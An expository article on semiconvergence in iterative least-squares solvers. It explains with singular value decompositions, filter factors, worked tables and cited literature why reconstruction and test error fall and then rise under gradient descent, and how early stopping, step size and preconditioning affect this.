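# Semiconvergence in least squares: why test error falls and then rises as iterations proceed

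## Least squares, singular values and noise

Semiconvergence is a pattern seen in iterative solvers, which are algorithms that solve large systems of equations through a series of guesses. When the data contain noise, the guesses usually approach the truth for a while and then move away from it, even though they keep fitting the data better. Keeping a guess from before the end of this process is called early stopping. Semiconvergence occurs in X-ray tomography, the sharpening of blurred photographs, regression with many overlapping variables and the training of neural networks. Least squares is the simplest case, where a few lines of algebra are enough to find the cause.

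### The problem

Take a blurred photograph. The brightnesses of the pixels in the sharp image form a list of numbers w*, which nobody has seen. The camera records another list, y, in which each number is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels plus a small random error. If the weights go into a matrix X, with one row for each measurement, then

y = Xw* + e

where e is the noise. It has mean zero and variance τ² in each measurement, independently of the others. The photographer has y and, after testing the lens, X, and wants w*. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, describes such inverse problems as arising wherever a quantity escapes direct measurement and one has to infer it by comparing observations with the output of a model. Regression leads to the same equation. There each row of X might describe a house by its floor area, number of rooms and so on, y holds the sale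 prices, and w* holds the coefficients that link the two.

Least squares chooses the w that minimises the loss ½‖y − Xw‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the data y and the predictions Xw. It recovers w* exactly when there is no noise and there are enough measurements.

A camera with two pixels shows how deblurring can amplify noise. Suppose each reading mixes 55 per cent of its own pixel with 45 per cent of its neighbour, and the true brightnesses are 10 and 6. The noise-free readings are then 8.2 and 7.8. The blur keeps the average at 8 but shrinks the gap from 4 to 0.4, so exact deblurring keeps the average and multiplies the gap by ten. If noise adds 0.3 to the first reading and subtracts 0.3 from the second, the readings become 8.5 and 7.5. Deblurring then expands their gap from 1 to 10 and gives brightnesses of 13 and 3, so an error of 0.3 in each reading becomes an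 error of 3 in each pixel. If both readings were instead 0.3 too high, only the average would be wrong, and the error in each pixel would stay at 0.3.

### Singular values

Average and gap are convenient coordinates for this camera because the blur acts on each of them separately. The singular value decomposition supplies coordinates of this kind for any matrix. It writes X as a sum of r simple pieces,

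X = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

in which the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of coefficients, the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of data, and the singular values σ_i are positive numbers in descending order. The matrix turns v_i into σ_i u_i. Along each singular direction v_i, in other words, X does nothing more complicated than multiply by a number. The two-pixel camera has singular values 1 (for the average) and 0.1 (for the gap).

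Let c_i be the coordinate of w* along v_i, and let y_i and e_i be the coordinates of the data and the noise along u_i. The system of equations, however large, then falls apart into r equations with one unknown each:

y_i = σ_i c_i + e_i

Least squares solves each by dividing by σ_i, and so returns

y_i/σ_i = c_i + e_i/σ_i

The first term is the truth and the second is magnified noise. The change of coordinates is a rotation, so the noise still has variance τ² along every u_i. Dividing by σ_i changes that variance to τ²/σ_i². Summing over the directions gives an expected squared distance from the truth of τ²(1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_r²), and the smallest singular values dominate this sum. With τ = 0.3, the two-pixel camera has an expected squared error of 9.09, of which the gap contributes 9.

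Real problems are much worse than this, because their singular values span a much wider range than one to ten. *On the Choice of Subspace for the Quasi-minimal Residual Method* (2025) points out that when the singular values decay rapidly, the reciprocals 1/σ_i grow so large that they amplify even small components of the noise. In image deblurring, small singular values correspond to fine detail, because a blur barely changes a gradual shift from light to dark but averages a fine chequerboard almost to grey. According to *Projected iterated Tikhonov regularization in low precision* (2025), noise enters the computed solution at these high frequencies, so solving the deblurring equations exactly gives a picture obscured by speckle. In regression, small singular values come from features that nearly duplicate one another. If floor area and number of rooms rise and fall together, the data determine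 their combined effect well but provide little information about how to divide it between them, so least squares may return a huge positive coefficient for one and a huge negative coefficient for the other.

Hansen, Hayami and Morikuni (2021), in *GMRES Methods for Tomographic Reconstruction with an Unmatched Back Projector*, note that when a physical inverse problem is turned into a matrix, the coordinates of the noise-free data, σ_i c_i, shrink faster on average than the singular values σ_i. The c_i must therefore shrink too. The directions in which the noise is largest after division by σ_i thus tend to hold the least of the image, and leaving them out loses little of it. Nothing guarantees this for regression, where an important effect may lie along a direction with a small singular value.

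With fewer measurements than unknowns, some directions in coefficient space have no singular value. The data contain no information about these directions, and the usual convention is to set the components of w along them to zero. If there are more measurements than unknowns, no choice of w can fit part of the noise, which stays in the misfit however long a solver runs. For example, one of the test problems that Hansen and colleagues built has 23,040 X-ray measurements and an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 unknowns, so the noise in at least 6,656 directions of its data space cannot be fitted.

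### Gradient descent and three kinds of error

Nobody computes a singular value decomposition for a really large problem. The larger test matrix of Hansen and colleagues has 252,000 rows and 176,400 columns, and they could not compute enough of its singular components to analyse it. In tomography the matrix may not even fit in memory, and programs supply only its products with given vectors. Iterative solvers need nothing more. The plainest of them, gradient descent, starts from w_0 = 0 and repeats

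w_k = w_{k−1} + ηXᵀ(y − Xw_{k−1})

The bracket is the current misfit. Multiplying by Xᵀ sends each part of the misfit back to the pixels that contributed to it, and the step size η controls how far the guess moves. The iteration converges to the least-squares solution if η lies between 0 and 2/σ_1², the range that the textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* gives. For small steps, the result depends mainly on the training time t = ηk, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps gives almost the same guess.

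We can measure the error of a guess w_k in three ways. The training error is the squared misfit ‖y − Xw_k‖² on the noisy data. One can compute it from the data alone, and it never rises under gradient descent with a permitted step size. The reconstruction error ‖w_k − w*‖² is the squared distance to the true coefficients, which matters when the goal is to recover the coefficients themselves, as with a picture. The test error is the expected squared error of predictions on new data, which matters when the goal is to predict, as with house prices. For a new input x_0, it equals the expected value of (x_0ᵀw_k − x_0ᵀw*)² plus the noise variance τ² of the new measurement, which no method can remove. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, drop that constant and call the rest prediction risk.

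Reconstruction error and test error can differ greatly for the same estimate. If new inputs vary equally in all directions, the two agree up to the constant and a scale factor. If new inputs resemble the old ones, they vary little along the directions with small singular values, so a wrong coefficient there has little effect on predictions. The exact solution for the two-pixel camera is off by 3 at each pixel, yet it predicts readings of 8.5 and 7.5 where the noise-free values are 8.2 and 7.8, an error of only 0.3. The same is true of a regression with far more measurements than features. It becomes less true as the number of features approaches the number of measurements, because some singular values are then small by chance in the sample, and new inputs vary more along those directions than the old ones did.

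The table follows gradient descent on the two-pixel camera, with readings of 8.5 and 7.5 and a step size of 1.

| Step | Estimated pixels | Training error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 128.5 | 136 |
| 1 | 8.05 and 7.95 | 0.49 | 7.6 |
| 51 | 10.0 and 6.0 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| 200 | 12.3 and 3.7 | 0.009 | 10.9 |
| limit | 13 and 3 | 0 | 18 |

This is semiconvergence, in which the error against the truth falls and later rises as the solver converges on noisy data. The training error does not show the turn at step 51. Roughly, gradient descent fits directions with large singular values first, so it fits much of the signal before most of the noise. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) splits the error into a noise-free part that shrinks to zero and a noise part that grows.

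Early stopping works better in this example than in a larger problem, because only the gap is uncertain after the first step and stopping at the right step can correct it. In an image with thousands of uncertain directions, every stopping point is a compromise. The best step to stop at also depends on the noise. If the noise had lowered the first reading by 0.3 and raised the second by 0.3, the reconstruction error would have been smallest at step 1 and would have grown with every later step.

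Hansen and colleagues found the same fall and rise on their 16,384-pixel problem, with noise at 0.3 per cent of the data. LSQR, a faster relative of gradient descent, came closest to the true image after 61 to 64 steps, depending on how they had built the matrix. Its error was then roughly 9 to 10 per cent of the image's norm. They had made the data with the same matrix that they used for the reconstruction, a simplification known as an "inverse crime". No matrix describes a real scanner perfectly, so real data would add further errors. The effect also does not depend on a single draw of the noise or a single algorithm. *On spectral properties and fast initial convergence of the Kaczmarz method* (2026) repeats a test problem with 25 draws, and two solvers of quite different design both semiconverge.

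### Origins of the method and the name

Researchers who work on inverse problems call gradient descent for least squares Landweber iteration. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, *An Iteration Formula for Fredholm Integral Equations of the First Kind*, Landweber (1951) wanted to improve a good first approximation to the flow around long bodies with a circular cross-section. Landweber noted the "disagreeable possibility" that the error may grow at some points beyond some step, and suggested stopping when it becomes unacceptable, but was concerned with equations that have no exact solution, not with noisy measurements. In *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974), Strand worked out how the iteration responds to each singular direction and how to shape that response. Nikazad and Heidarzade (2017), in *Choosing the relaxation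 parameter in sequential block-iterative methods for linear systems*, credit the name "Landweber iteration" to Natterer's 1986 book on tomography. In a later survey, *Numerical Methods in Tomography*, Natterer (1999) listed stopping early, "typically after 12 steps", as an obvious remedy for the excess detail produced by another iterative method, expectation maximisation. Neural-network researchers arrived at early stopping independently. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard (1989) trained small networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes through the data, their largest network's accuracy rose from 47.2 to 91.1 per cent on the training points but fell from 40.5 to 28.1 per cent on test points. They recommended monitoring the score on an independent test set and halting when it stopped improving, and cited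 nothing from the literature on inverse problems.

The word, often hyphenated, is still used in Natterer's sense, for instance in *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026). In linear algebra, it has an unrelated meaning. A semiconvergent matrix is a square matrix whose powers approach a limit, which need not be zero.

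## How gradient descent fits large singular values first

On the two-pixel camera, gradient descent found the average brightness in one step but took 51 steps to bring the gap near its true value. The singular value decomposition explains the difference by splitting both the least-squares problem and the iteration into separate equations with one unknown each.

### The filter factor

Let a_k be the coordinate of the guess w_k along the singular direction v_i. The prediction Xw_{k−1} then has the coordinate σ_i a_{k−1} along u_i, and the misfit there is y_i − σ_i a_{k−1}. Just as X turns v_i into σ_i u_i, its transpose Xᵀ turns u_i into σ_i v_i. Along v_i, the update therefore reads

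a_k = a_{k−1} + ησ_i(y_i − σ_i a_{k−1})

No other direction appears in this equation. The coordinate stops changing when it reaches the least-squares value y_i/σ_i, and subtracting that value from both sides gives

a_k − y_i/σ_i = (1 − ησ_i²)(a_{k−1} − y_i/σ_i)

Every step multiplies the remaining distance by the same number. Starting from zero, the guess after k steps is

a_k = [1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^k] y_i/σ_i

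The bracket is the filter factor, the fraction of the full least-squares fit reached along v_i. Jin (2022), in *Topics in Numerical Analysis II*, derives the same expression for Landweber iteration. For the camera's gap, σ_i² is 0.01 and the step size is 1, so the filter factor after 51 steps is 1 − 0.99^51, or 0.40. The full least-squares estimate of the gap is 10 because of the noise, so the estimate after 51 steps is 4, which happens to be the true gap.

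The square in σ_i² comes from multiplying by σ_i twice. Suppose a coefficient is wrong by 1 along a direction with singular value 0.1. The predictions are wrong by 0.1, and multiplying this misfit by Xᵀ shrinks it again, to 0.01. With a step size of 1, gradient descent therefore corrects one per cent of the error in one step, whereas it would correct all of the error along a direction with singular value 1. The data y_i do not affect the speed, so signal and noise along the same direction enter the guess at the same rate.

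The misfit along u_i after k steps is (1 − ησ_i²)^k y_i. It never grows in size as long as 1 − ησ_i² lies between −1 and 1, so the training error never rises. The error usually falls steeply at first and then very slowly. Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works* attributes the early "explosion of progress" to the directions with large singular values, which are fitted first and leave only the slow ones.

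The step size need not be constant. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) solves the iteration for any sequence of step sizes η_1, η_2, … and any starting point. The power (1 − ησ_i²)^k becomes the product of the numbers 1 − η_jσ_i², and the directions still evolve independently. Steps that shrink quickly can have the same effect as early stopping. If η_j = 1/j², the steps add up to only 1.64 however long the solver runs, and a direction with σ_i² = 0.01 never gets beyond about 1.6 per cent of its least-squares value.

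### Fitting times

For small steps, the formula becomes simpler. Hold the training time t = ηk fixed and let η shrink, and (1 − ησ_i²)^k approaches exp(−tσ_i²). The filter factor is then

1 − exp(−tσ_i²)

This is the filter factor of gradient flow, in which the guess moves continuously. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a machine-learning paper, states the discrete and continuous forms side by side. They are close along slow directions. For the camera's gap at t = 51, gradient flow gives 0.400 and gradient descent 0.401. Along the average, gradient descent with a step size of 1 finishes in one step, while gradient flow has covered 63 per cent at t = 1. Ali and colleagues bound the distance between the two guesses, for step sizes below 1/σ_1², by

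(η/2)‖Xᵀy‖(exp(tσ_1²) − 1)

The bound shows that the two estimates agree in the limit as η shrinks to zero at a fixed t. It is of little use for long runs because it grows exponentially with t, even though both estimates approach the same solution.

Setting the filter factor to one half gives a fitting time of ln 2/σ_i². The table lists this time and the filter factors of gradient flow for four directions.

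| σ_i² | Half-fit time | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

A direction with a singular value ten times smaller takes a hundred times longer to fit. At t = 100, gradient flow has almost finished along the top two directions but has covered only a tenth of the distance along the bottom one. The boundary between fitted and unfitted directions is gradual. A direction's filter factor rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as t grows about 22-fold, so directions with similar singular values are fitted mostly at the same time.

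When tσ_i² is far below 1, the filter factor is roughly tσ_i². Gradient descent then multiplies the data coordinate y_i by about tσ_i, whereas least squares multiplies it by 1/σ_i. With σ_i = 0.001 and t = 100, the two multipliers are 0.1 and 1,000. As Jin points out, gradient descent's multiplier after a fixed number of steps goes to zero as σ_i does, which limits how much the noise is magnified.

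### Limits on the step size

Larger steps reduce the number of iterations needed, but only up to a point. The distance to the least-squares value shrinks along v_i only if η is below 2/σ_i². This bound is smallest for the largest singular value, so η must stay below 2/σ_1² for every direction to converge. At η = 2/σ_1², the filter factor of the top direction alternates between 2 and 0, and with larger steps its oscillations grow without bound.

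The largest singular value therefore limits the step size for every direction. With σ_1² = 1, the step size η must stay below 2, so a direction with σ_i² = 0.001 needs at least about 350 steps to reach half its least-squares value. Multiplying the matrix by ten does not help, because every σ_i² grows a hundredfold and the permitted step size shrinks by the same factor. The number of steps the slowest direction needs depends instead on the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared singular value, σ_1²/σ_r², which Distill calls the condition number.

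For step sizes between 1/σ_1² and 2/σ_1², 1 − ησ_1² is negative, so the top direction overshoots. With ησ_1² = 1.5, its filter factor is 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.94 over the first four steps as it settles towards 1. With ησ_1² = 1.9, it starts at 1.9, drops to 0.19 and takes dozens of steps to settle. The step size η = 2/(σ_1² + σ_r²) makes the slowest direction converge as fast as possible, because the top and bottom directions then converge at the same rate. With a larger η, the top direction is the slowest.

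Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, studied how this reversal affects an early-stopped solution. They compared runs with step sizes above and below 2/(σ_1² + σ_r²), stopping both at the same training loss. An error d in the coefficient along v_i adds ½σ_i²d² to the loss, so the same remaining loss corresponds to a much smaller coefficient error along the top direction than along the bottom one. Under their assumptions, the reconstruction error after large steps is at most 34/κ times the error after small steps, where κ is the condition number. For κ = 10,000, the bound is 0.34 per cent of the error after small steps.

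The result applies only when the least-squares solution is already close to the truth relative to the target loss, so it covers problems with little noise. With much noise, fitting the direction with the smallest singular value early would do harm. The range of suitable step sizes is also very narrow in badly conditioned problems. For example, it runs from 1.998 to 2 when the squared singular values range from 1 down to 0.001. For ordinary step sizes, the order in the table holds.

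### Directions that never move

Gradient descent never changes the guess along a direction in coefficient space that X maps to zero, which includes any direction with σ_i = 0. An example is a pattern of pixels that adds nothing to any X-ray measurement. The starting guess's component along such a direction remains in the final answer. Along the other directions, the starting value a_0 fades as the fit proceeds, and its weight in the current guess is one minus the filter factor.

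Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions along which the coefficients never move a "frozen subspace". In their model, the true and starting coefficients are both random with mean zero. Starting from zero leaves an expected squared error along each frozen direction equal to the variance of the true coefficients. Starting from random values with the same variance doubles that error, and training cannot remove it. This is a good reason to start at zero when nothing is known about the true coefficients.

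A good starting guess can help for the same reason. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* gives the general rule that the iteration converges to the least-squares solution nearest the starting guess. In a tomography scan with too few X-rays, a reconstruction that starts from an earlier scan of the same patient would keep that scan's values for every pattern the new measurements miss. Juhos (2022), in *CNN-based regularisation for CT image reconstructions*, alternates algebraic steps with a neural network meant to fill in these missing patterns. The filled-in values cannot be checked against the measurements.

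In practice, a direction with a tiny singular value is also frozen. At σ_i² = 10^−8, the half-fit time is 69 million.

### The effective number of fitted directions

Adding up the filter factors gives a single measure of how much of the data the solver has fitted:

d(t) = Σ_i [1 − exp(−tσ_i²)]

The number of fitted directions, d(t), starts at 0 and rises towards r, the number of nonzero singular values. A half-fitted direction counts as half. In the table above, the columns add up to 0.74, 1.74, 2.73 and 3.63, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about one direction. The growth rate depends on the singular values. If σ_i² falls as 1/i² over a long range, d(t) grows roughly as the square root of t, so fitting twice as many directions takes about four times as long.

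Statisticians call the sum of the filter factors the effective degrees of freedom. The predictions on the training data after k steps are a matrix H_k times y, and the filter factors are the nonzero eigenvalues of H_k. Their sum is therefore the trace of H_k, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is how far one fitted value moves when its own measurement changes by one unit. The trace is 0 when the solver has fitted nothing and n when it interpolates n measurements. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) uses the trace in a formula that corrects the training error for the flexibility of the fit.

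Under gradient flow, d(t) can only rise. The same is true under gradient descent for step sizes up to 1/σ_1². Larger steps make the top filter factor oscillate above and below 1, and d(t) may oscillate too.

### Rescaling and preconditioning

The order of fitting depends on the units of the features. For example, suppose a regression predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and assume for simplicity that the two columns of X are perpendicular, so that each feature is a singular direction. Changing the unit of area from square metres to square feet multiplies the area column by 10.8 and the corresponding σ_i² by 116. Gradient flow then fits the effect of area 116 times faster, although the least-squares predictions don't change.

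Preconditioning makes the same kind of change inside the solver. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix P:

w_k = w_{k−1} + ηPXᵀ(y − Xw_{k−1})

If P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, multiplying the gradient by P is equivalent to running ordinary gradient descent on the matrix XP^{1/2}, with the coefficients measured in new coordinates. The singular values of XP^{1/2} therefore determine the order in which components are fitted. A diagonal P gives each feature its own step size, which has the same effect as rescaling the columns of X. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) analyses this case.

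*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) considers preconditioners of the form P = (XᵀX)^p. In least squares, this replaces σ_i² in the filter factor with σ_i^{2(p+1)}. Ordinary gradient descent has p = 0. A positive p makes gradient descent fit directions with large singular values even faster relative to those with small ones, p = −1 fits all directions at the same speed, and p below −1 fits the smallest singular values first.

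With p = −1, early stopping loses almost all its benefit for the two-pixel camera. The guess moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to the least-squares solution (13, 3), and the smallest reconstruction error on that line is 12.9, compared with less than 0.001 for ordinary gradient descent.

Whether equal speeds harm generalisation depends on where the signal lies. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, found that whitening, which rescales the data to make the singular values equal, can reduce or prevent generalisation. Some second-order methods, which precondition with the curvature of the loss, had the same effect. Regularised versions offered a compromise, and sometimes generalised better than plain gradient descent.

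In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) worked out the trade-off for regression with more features than measurements. Preconditioning with the inverse covariance of the training inputs changes the path but not the endpoint. Using the inverse covariance of the population of inputs also changes the endpoint, where it gives the lowest noise error among a broad class of preconditioners. Plain gradient descent has lower approximation error there when the true coefficients are about equally large in every direction, and higher approximation error when they are concentrated where the inputs vary least. Because early stopping reduces the noise error, it can favour plain gradient descent even where the preconditioned solver would have lower test error at convergence.

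A preconditioner between these extremes can save time without losing accuracy. Amari and colleagues proved that, for a class of kernel regression problems (least-squares problems with very many features), such a preconditioner with early stopping reduces error at the best possible rate. It needs a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of measurements, whereas plain gradient descent needs a power of that number.

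Yoshida and Nitanda tested how the signal's position affects overfitting by training small neural networks on 200 noisy examples with ten input features. When the target depended only on the input direction with the largest variance, values of p near 0 limited overfitting best. Lower values did better when the target depended only on the direction with the smallest variance.

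## Why the error falls and then rises

Along any one singular direction, gradient descent fits signal and noise at the same rate, so it doesn't separate them. Test error still falls at first because the error due to missing signal falls fastest at the start, while the error due to noise grows slowly. Test error later rises because the error due to noise is still growing when hardly any signal is left to fit.

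### Approximation error and noise error

After training time t, gradient flow from a zero start has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−tσ_i²) of the distance to the least-squares value c_i + e_i/σ_i. Subtracting the true coefficient c_i leaves an error along v_i of

−exp(−tσ_i²) c_i + (1 − exp(−tσ_i²)) e_i/σ_i

The first term is signal that the solver has not yet fitted, and the second is noise that it has. To get the expected reconstruction error, square this expression, average over the noise and add up the directions. The noise has mean zero, so the product of the two terms averages to zero, and two sums remain:

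approximation error = Σ_i c_i² exp(−2tσ_i²)

noise error = Σ_i (τ²/σ_i²)(1 − exp(−tσ_i²))²

Ali and colleagues prove this formula for any fixed data matrix. The noise must have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation between measurements, but it need not be normally distributed. Directions that X maps to zero add the sum of their c_i², which training cannot change.

The approximation error falls from Σc_i² to zero, and the noise error rises from zero to its least-squares value, τ²Σ1/σ_i². Their sum could in principle fall or rise all the way. To rule this out, compare the rates of change along one direction. The approximation error falls at the rate

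2σ_i²c_i² exp(−2tσ_i²)

and the noise error grows at the rate

2τ² exp(−tσ_i²)(1 − exp(−tσ_i²))

At t = 0 the solver has not fitted anything yet, so the noise error's growth rate is zero. If there is any signal along the direction, the total error therefore falls at first, no matter how strong the noise is. Late in training, the approximation error falls at a rate proportional to exp(−2tσ_i²), which is far smaller than exp(−tσ_i²), the factor that roughly sets the noise error's growth rate. The noise error then grows faster than the approximation error falls, so even weak noise eventually makes the total error rise.

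Gradient descent with a fixed step size behaves the same way. In *Semi-convergence and Relaxation Parameters for a Class of SIRT Algorithms*, Elfving, Nikazad and Hansen (2010) studied a family of tomography solvers that includes it. They showed that, along a given direction, the unfitted signal shrinks and the fitted noise grows, both by less with each step. They note that the total error starts to rise when the error from fitted noise reaches the same order of magnitude as the error from unfitted signal.

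### The best time for one direction

Setting the two rates equal gives the time at which the expected error along v_i is smallest:

t_i = (1/σ_i²) ln(1 + σ_i²c_i²/τ²)

Advani and Saxe derived the same formula differently. They worked out when gradient flow shrinks a direction by the same amount as the best ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

At this time the filter factor equals σ_i²c_i²/(σ_i²c_i² + τ²). The numerator is the squared signal in the data coordinate y_i, and the denominator adds the expected squared noise. If half of y_i² is signal on average, the best estimate goes halfway to the least-squares value.

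If c_i is zero, the best time is zero, because there is only noise to fit. Without noise, the best time is infinite and the error never rises. Since ln(1 + x) is at most x, the best time is at most c_i²/τ², and it is close to that bound when the singular value is very small. The best time for a weak direction may therefore come long before the solver has fitted much of it.

The expected error along each direction falls until its own t_i and rises afterwards, so the total error falls until the earliest t_i and rises after the latest. This proves that semiconvergence occurs. Between those two times, the error falls along some directions and rises along others, so the total may have more than one minimum. Ali and colleagues looked for a formula for the overall best time when the true coefficients are random with equal variance, and reported that deriving one seems difficult.

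The argument assumes a fixed data matrix, a zero start, some noise and an error averaged over the noise. The zero start is only a convenience, since the same formulas hold from a starting value a_0 if c_i is replaced by the initial distance c_i − a_0. Averaging over the noise matters more, because with a single draw the error along a direction depends on where the least-squares value lies. If it lies beyond the true coefficient, the guess passes through the true coefficient on its way and the error briefly reaches zero. If it lies between zero and the true coefficient, the error falls throughout. If it lies on the other side of zero, the error rises throughout. A problem with thousands of directions averages over many such cases, so its error curve is usually close to the expected one.

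### An example with four directions

This example uses four directions with the singular values and coefficients below, and a noise variance τ² of 0.01. The table gives the error along each direction before any fitting, after complete fitting and at that direction's best time.

| σ_i² | Unfitted error c_i² | Fully fitted error τ²/σ_i² | Best time | Error at best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
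| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 22.3 | 0.200 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.010 |

Complete fitting greatly reduces the error along the top two directions but increases it along the bottom two, fourfold for σ_i² = 0.01 and a thousandfold for σ_i² = 0.001. The total error must fall until t = 1.0 and rise after t = 24.0. The next table shows the totals over time, and its last column gives the expected squared error in predicting the noise-free training outputs, Xw*.

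| Time | Approximation error | Noise error | Reconstruction error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 0 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.005 | 1.21 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.028 | 0.632 | 0.051 |
| 22 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.316 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.600 | 0.642 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 0.034 |
| limit | 0 | 11.11 | 11.11 | 0.040 |

The reconstruction error is smallest near t = 22, at 0.316. Stopping too early or too late by a factor of about 4.5 roughly doubles the error, so the stopping time does not have to be exact. Running to convergence gives an error of 11.11, about five times that of the all-zero guess.

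Using a single stopping time raises the error only slightly here. If each direction could stop at its own best time, the errors in the first table would add up to 0.311, less than two per cent below 0.316. The difference is small partly by luck, because the two directions with the largest errors at that point happen to have best times of 22 and 24. The best time for σ_i² = 1 is much earlier, but fitting that direction completely adds almost nothing to its error. Along σ_i² = 0.001, the solver has covered only two per cent of the distance by t = 22, so little of the noise there has entered the guess.

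### Why predictions suffer less

The prediction error in the last column reaches its minimum of 0.021 near t = 24 and then less than doubles, while the reconstruction error grows 35-fold. Even at convergence, the prediction error is less than four per cent of its starting value.

An error d in the coefficient along v_i changes the predictions by σ_i d, so the squared prediction error is the same sum over directions as the reconstruction error, with each term multiplied by σ_i². At convergence, the noise error in each direction is therefore τ² instead of τ²/σ_i², however small the singular value, and the four directions add up to 4 × 0.01 = 0.040. In the reconstruction error, the direction with σ_i² = 0.001 alone contributes 10 of the final 11.11. The weights do not affect the best time for each direction, so the prediction error must also fall until t = 1.0 and rise after t = 24.0.

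Test error therefore rises mildly if new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. It rises as steeply as the reconstruction error if the features of new inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the model that Advani and Saxe analyse.

In that model the training inputs also have uncorrelated features, so any small singular values arise by chance, and their size depends on the ratio of measurements to coefficients. With N coefficients and features of variance 1/N, a large problem with twice as many measurements as coefficients has no σ_i² below about 0.17, so the noise variance is magnified at most 6-fold. With half as many measurements as coefficients, half of the directions have no singular value and the rest have σ_i² of at least about 0.09, so the magnification is at most 12-fold. When the numbers of measurements and coefficients are equal, the values of σ_i² extend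 down to zero and the magnification has no such limit. Advani and Saxe found that the rise in test error is worst at this point, so using either fewer or more coefficients can reduce it. The formula closely matched the test error in their 20 simulated runs with 300 coefficients at each of the three ratios.

For other kinds of new input, the test error may not rise at the end, because it also contains products of the approximation errors along different directions, and these products may be negative. Cheng (2026), in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters*, calculated and simulated such cases with up to 512 measurements. The benefit of early stopping depended on the input variances, the sample size and the position of the signal, and in one setting no finite stopping time was better than running to convergence.

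### The discrete Picard condition

Semiconvergence occurs under weak conditions on the signal, but early stopping is useful only if the minimum error is low. Suppose the order of the four coefficients is reversed, so that c_i² is 0.01, 0.25, 1 and 1 from the largest singular value to the smallest. The reconstruction error still starts at 2.26, falls to a minimum and then rises to 11.11, but the minimum is now 1.52, near t = 73. Early stopping removes only a third of the initial error, compared with 86 per cent in the original order, because most of the signal is now in the components where the noise is strongest.

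In inverse problems such as deblurring, the noise-free data coordinates, σ_i c_i, usually shrink faster on average than the singular values σ_i, a property known as the discrete Picard condition. Hansen and colleagues point out that a finer grid of pixels adds smaller singular values, so the noise in the least-squares solution grows with the number of pixels, while the size of the true solution stays bounded under the Picard condition.

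*The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) illustrates the condition with a blurred image whose singular values span about thirteen orders of magnitude. The noise-free data coordinates decay towards zero along with the singular values.

Fitting a direction completely is better than leaving it at zero when τ²/σ_i² < c_i², or equivalently when σ_i|c_i| > τ. In a plot of the data coordinates in order of decreasing singular value, the useful directions are therefore those where the signal exceeds the noise. White noise has the same expected size in every coordinate, so the plot slopes down and then levels off at about τ. In the four-direction example, σ_i|c_i| is 1, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.003 and τ is 0.1, so the signal drops below the noise between the second and third directions.

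A common model of the condition makes the decay a power law,

σ_i|c_i| = aσ_i^{1+ζ}

with a positive exponent ζ. *The regularization theory of the Krylov iterative solvers LSQR and CGLS* (2017) uses a model of this kind, and cites Hansen's view that it is crude but reflects how real problems often behave. A larger ζ means that the signal is more concentrated in the directions with large singular values. Under this model, signal and noise are equal where σ_i = (τ/a)^{1/(1+ζ)}. A solver that fits directions down to that singular value needs a training time of roughly 1/σ_i², or

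(a/τ)^{2/(1+ζ)}

Regression data need not satisfy the Picard condition, and the coefficients may then look more like the reversed example.

### How noise and sample size move the best time

Less noise allows longer training. For a single direction the effect is weak, because the noise variance appears inside a logarithm. When τ² falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the best time for the direction with σ_i² = 1 moves from 2.4 to 4.6 and 6.9. For all four directions together, the effect is much stronger:

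| Noise variance | Best time | Smallest reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 105 | 0.10 |

As the noise decreases, directions with smaller singular values become worth fitting, and these take longer to fit. The power-law model predicts the same kind of growth in training time. With ζ = 1, the training time is proportional to 1/τ, so it rises about threefold for each tenfold fall in the noise variance.

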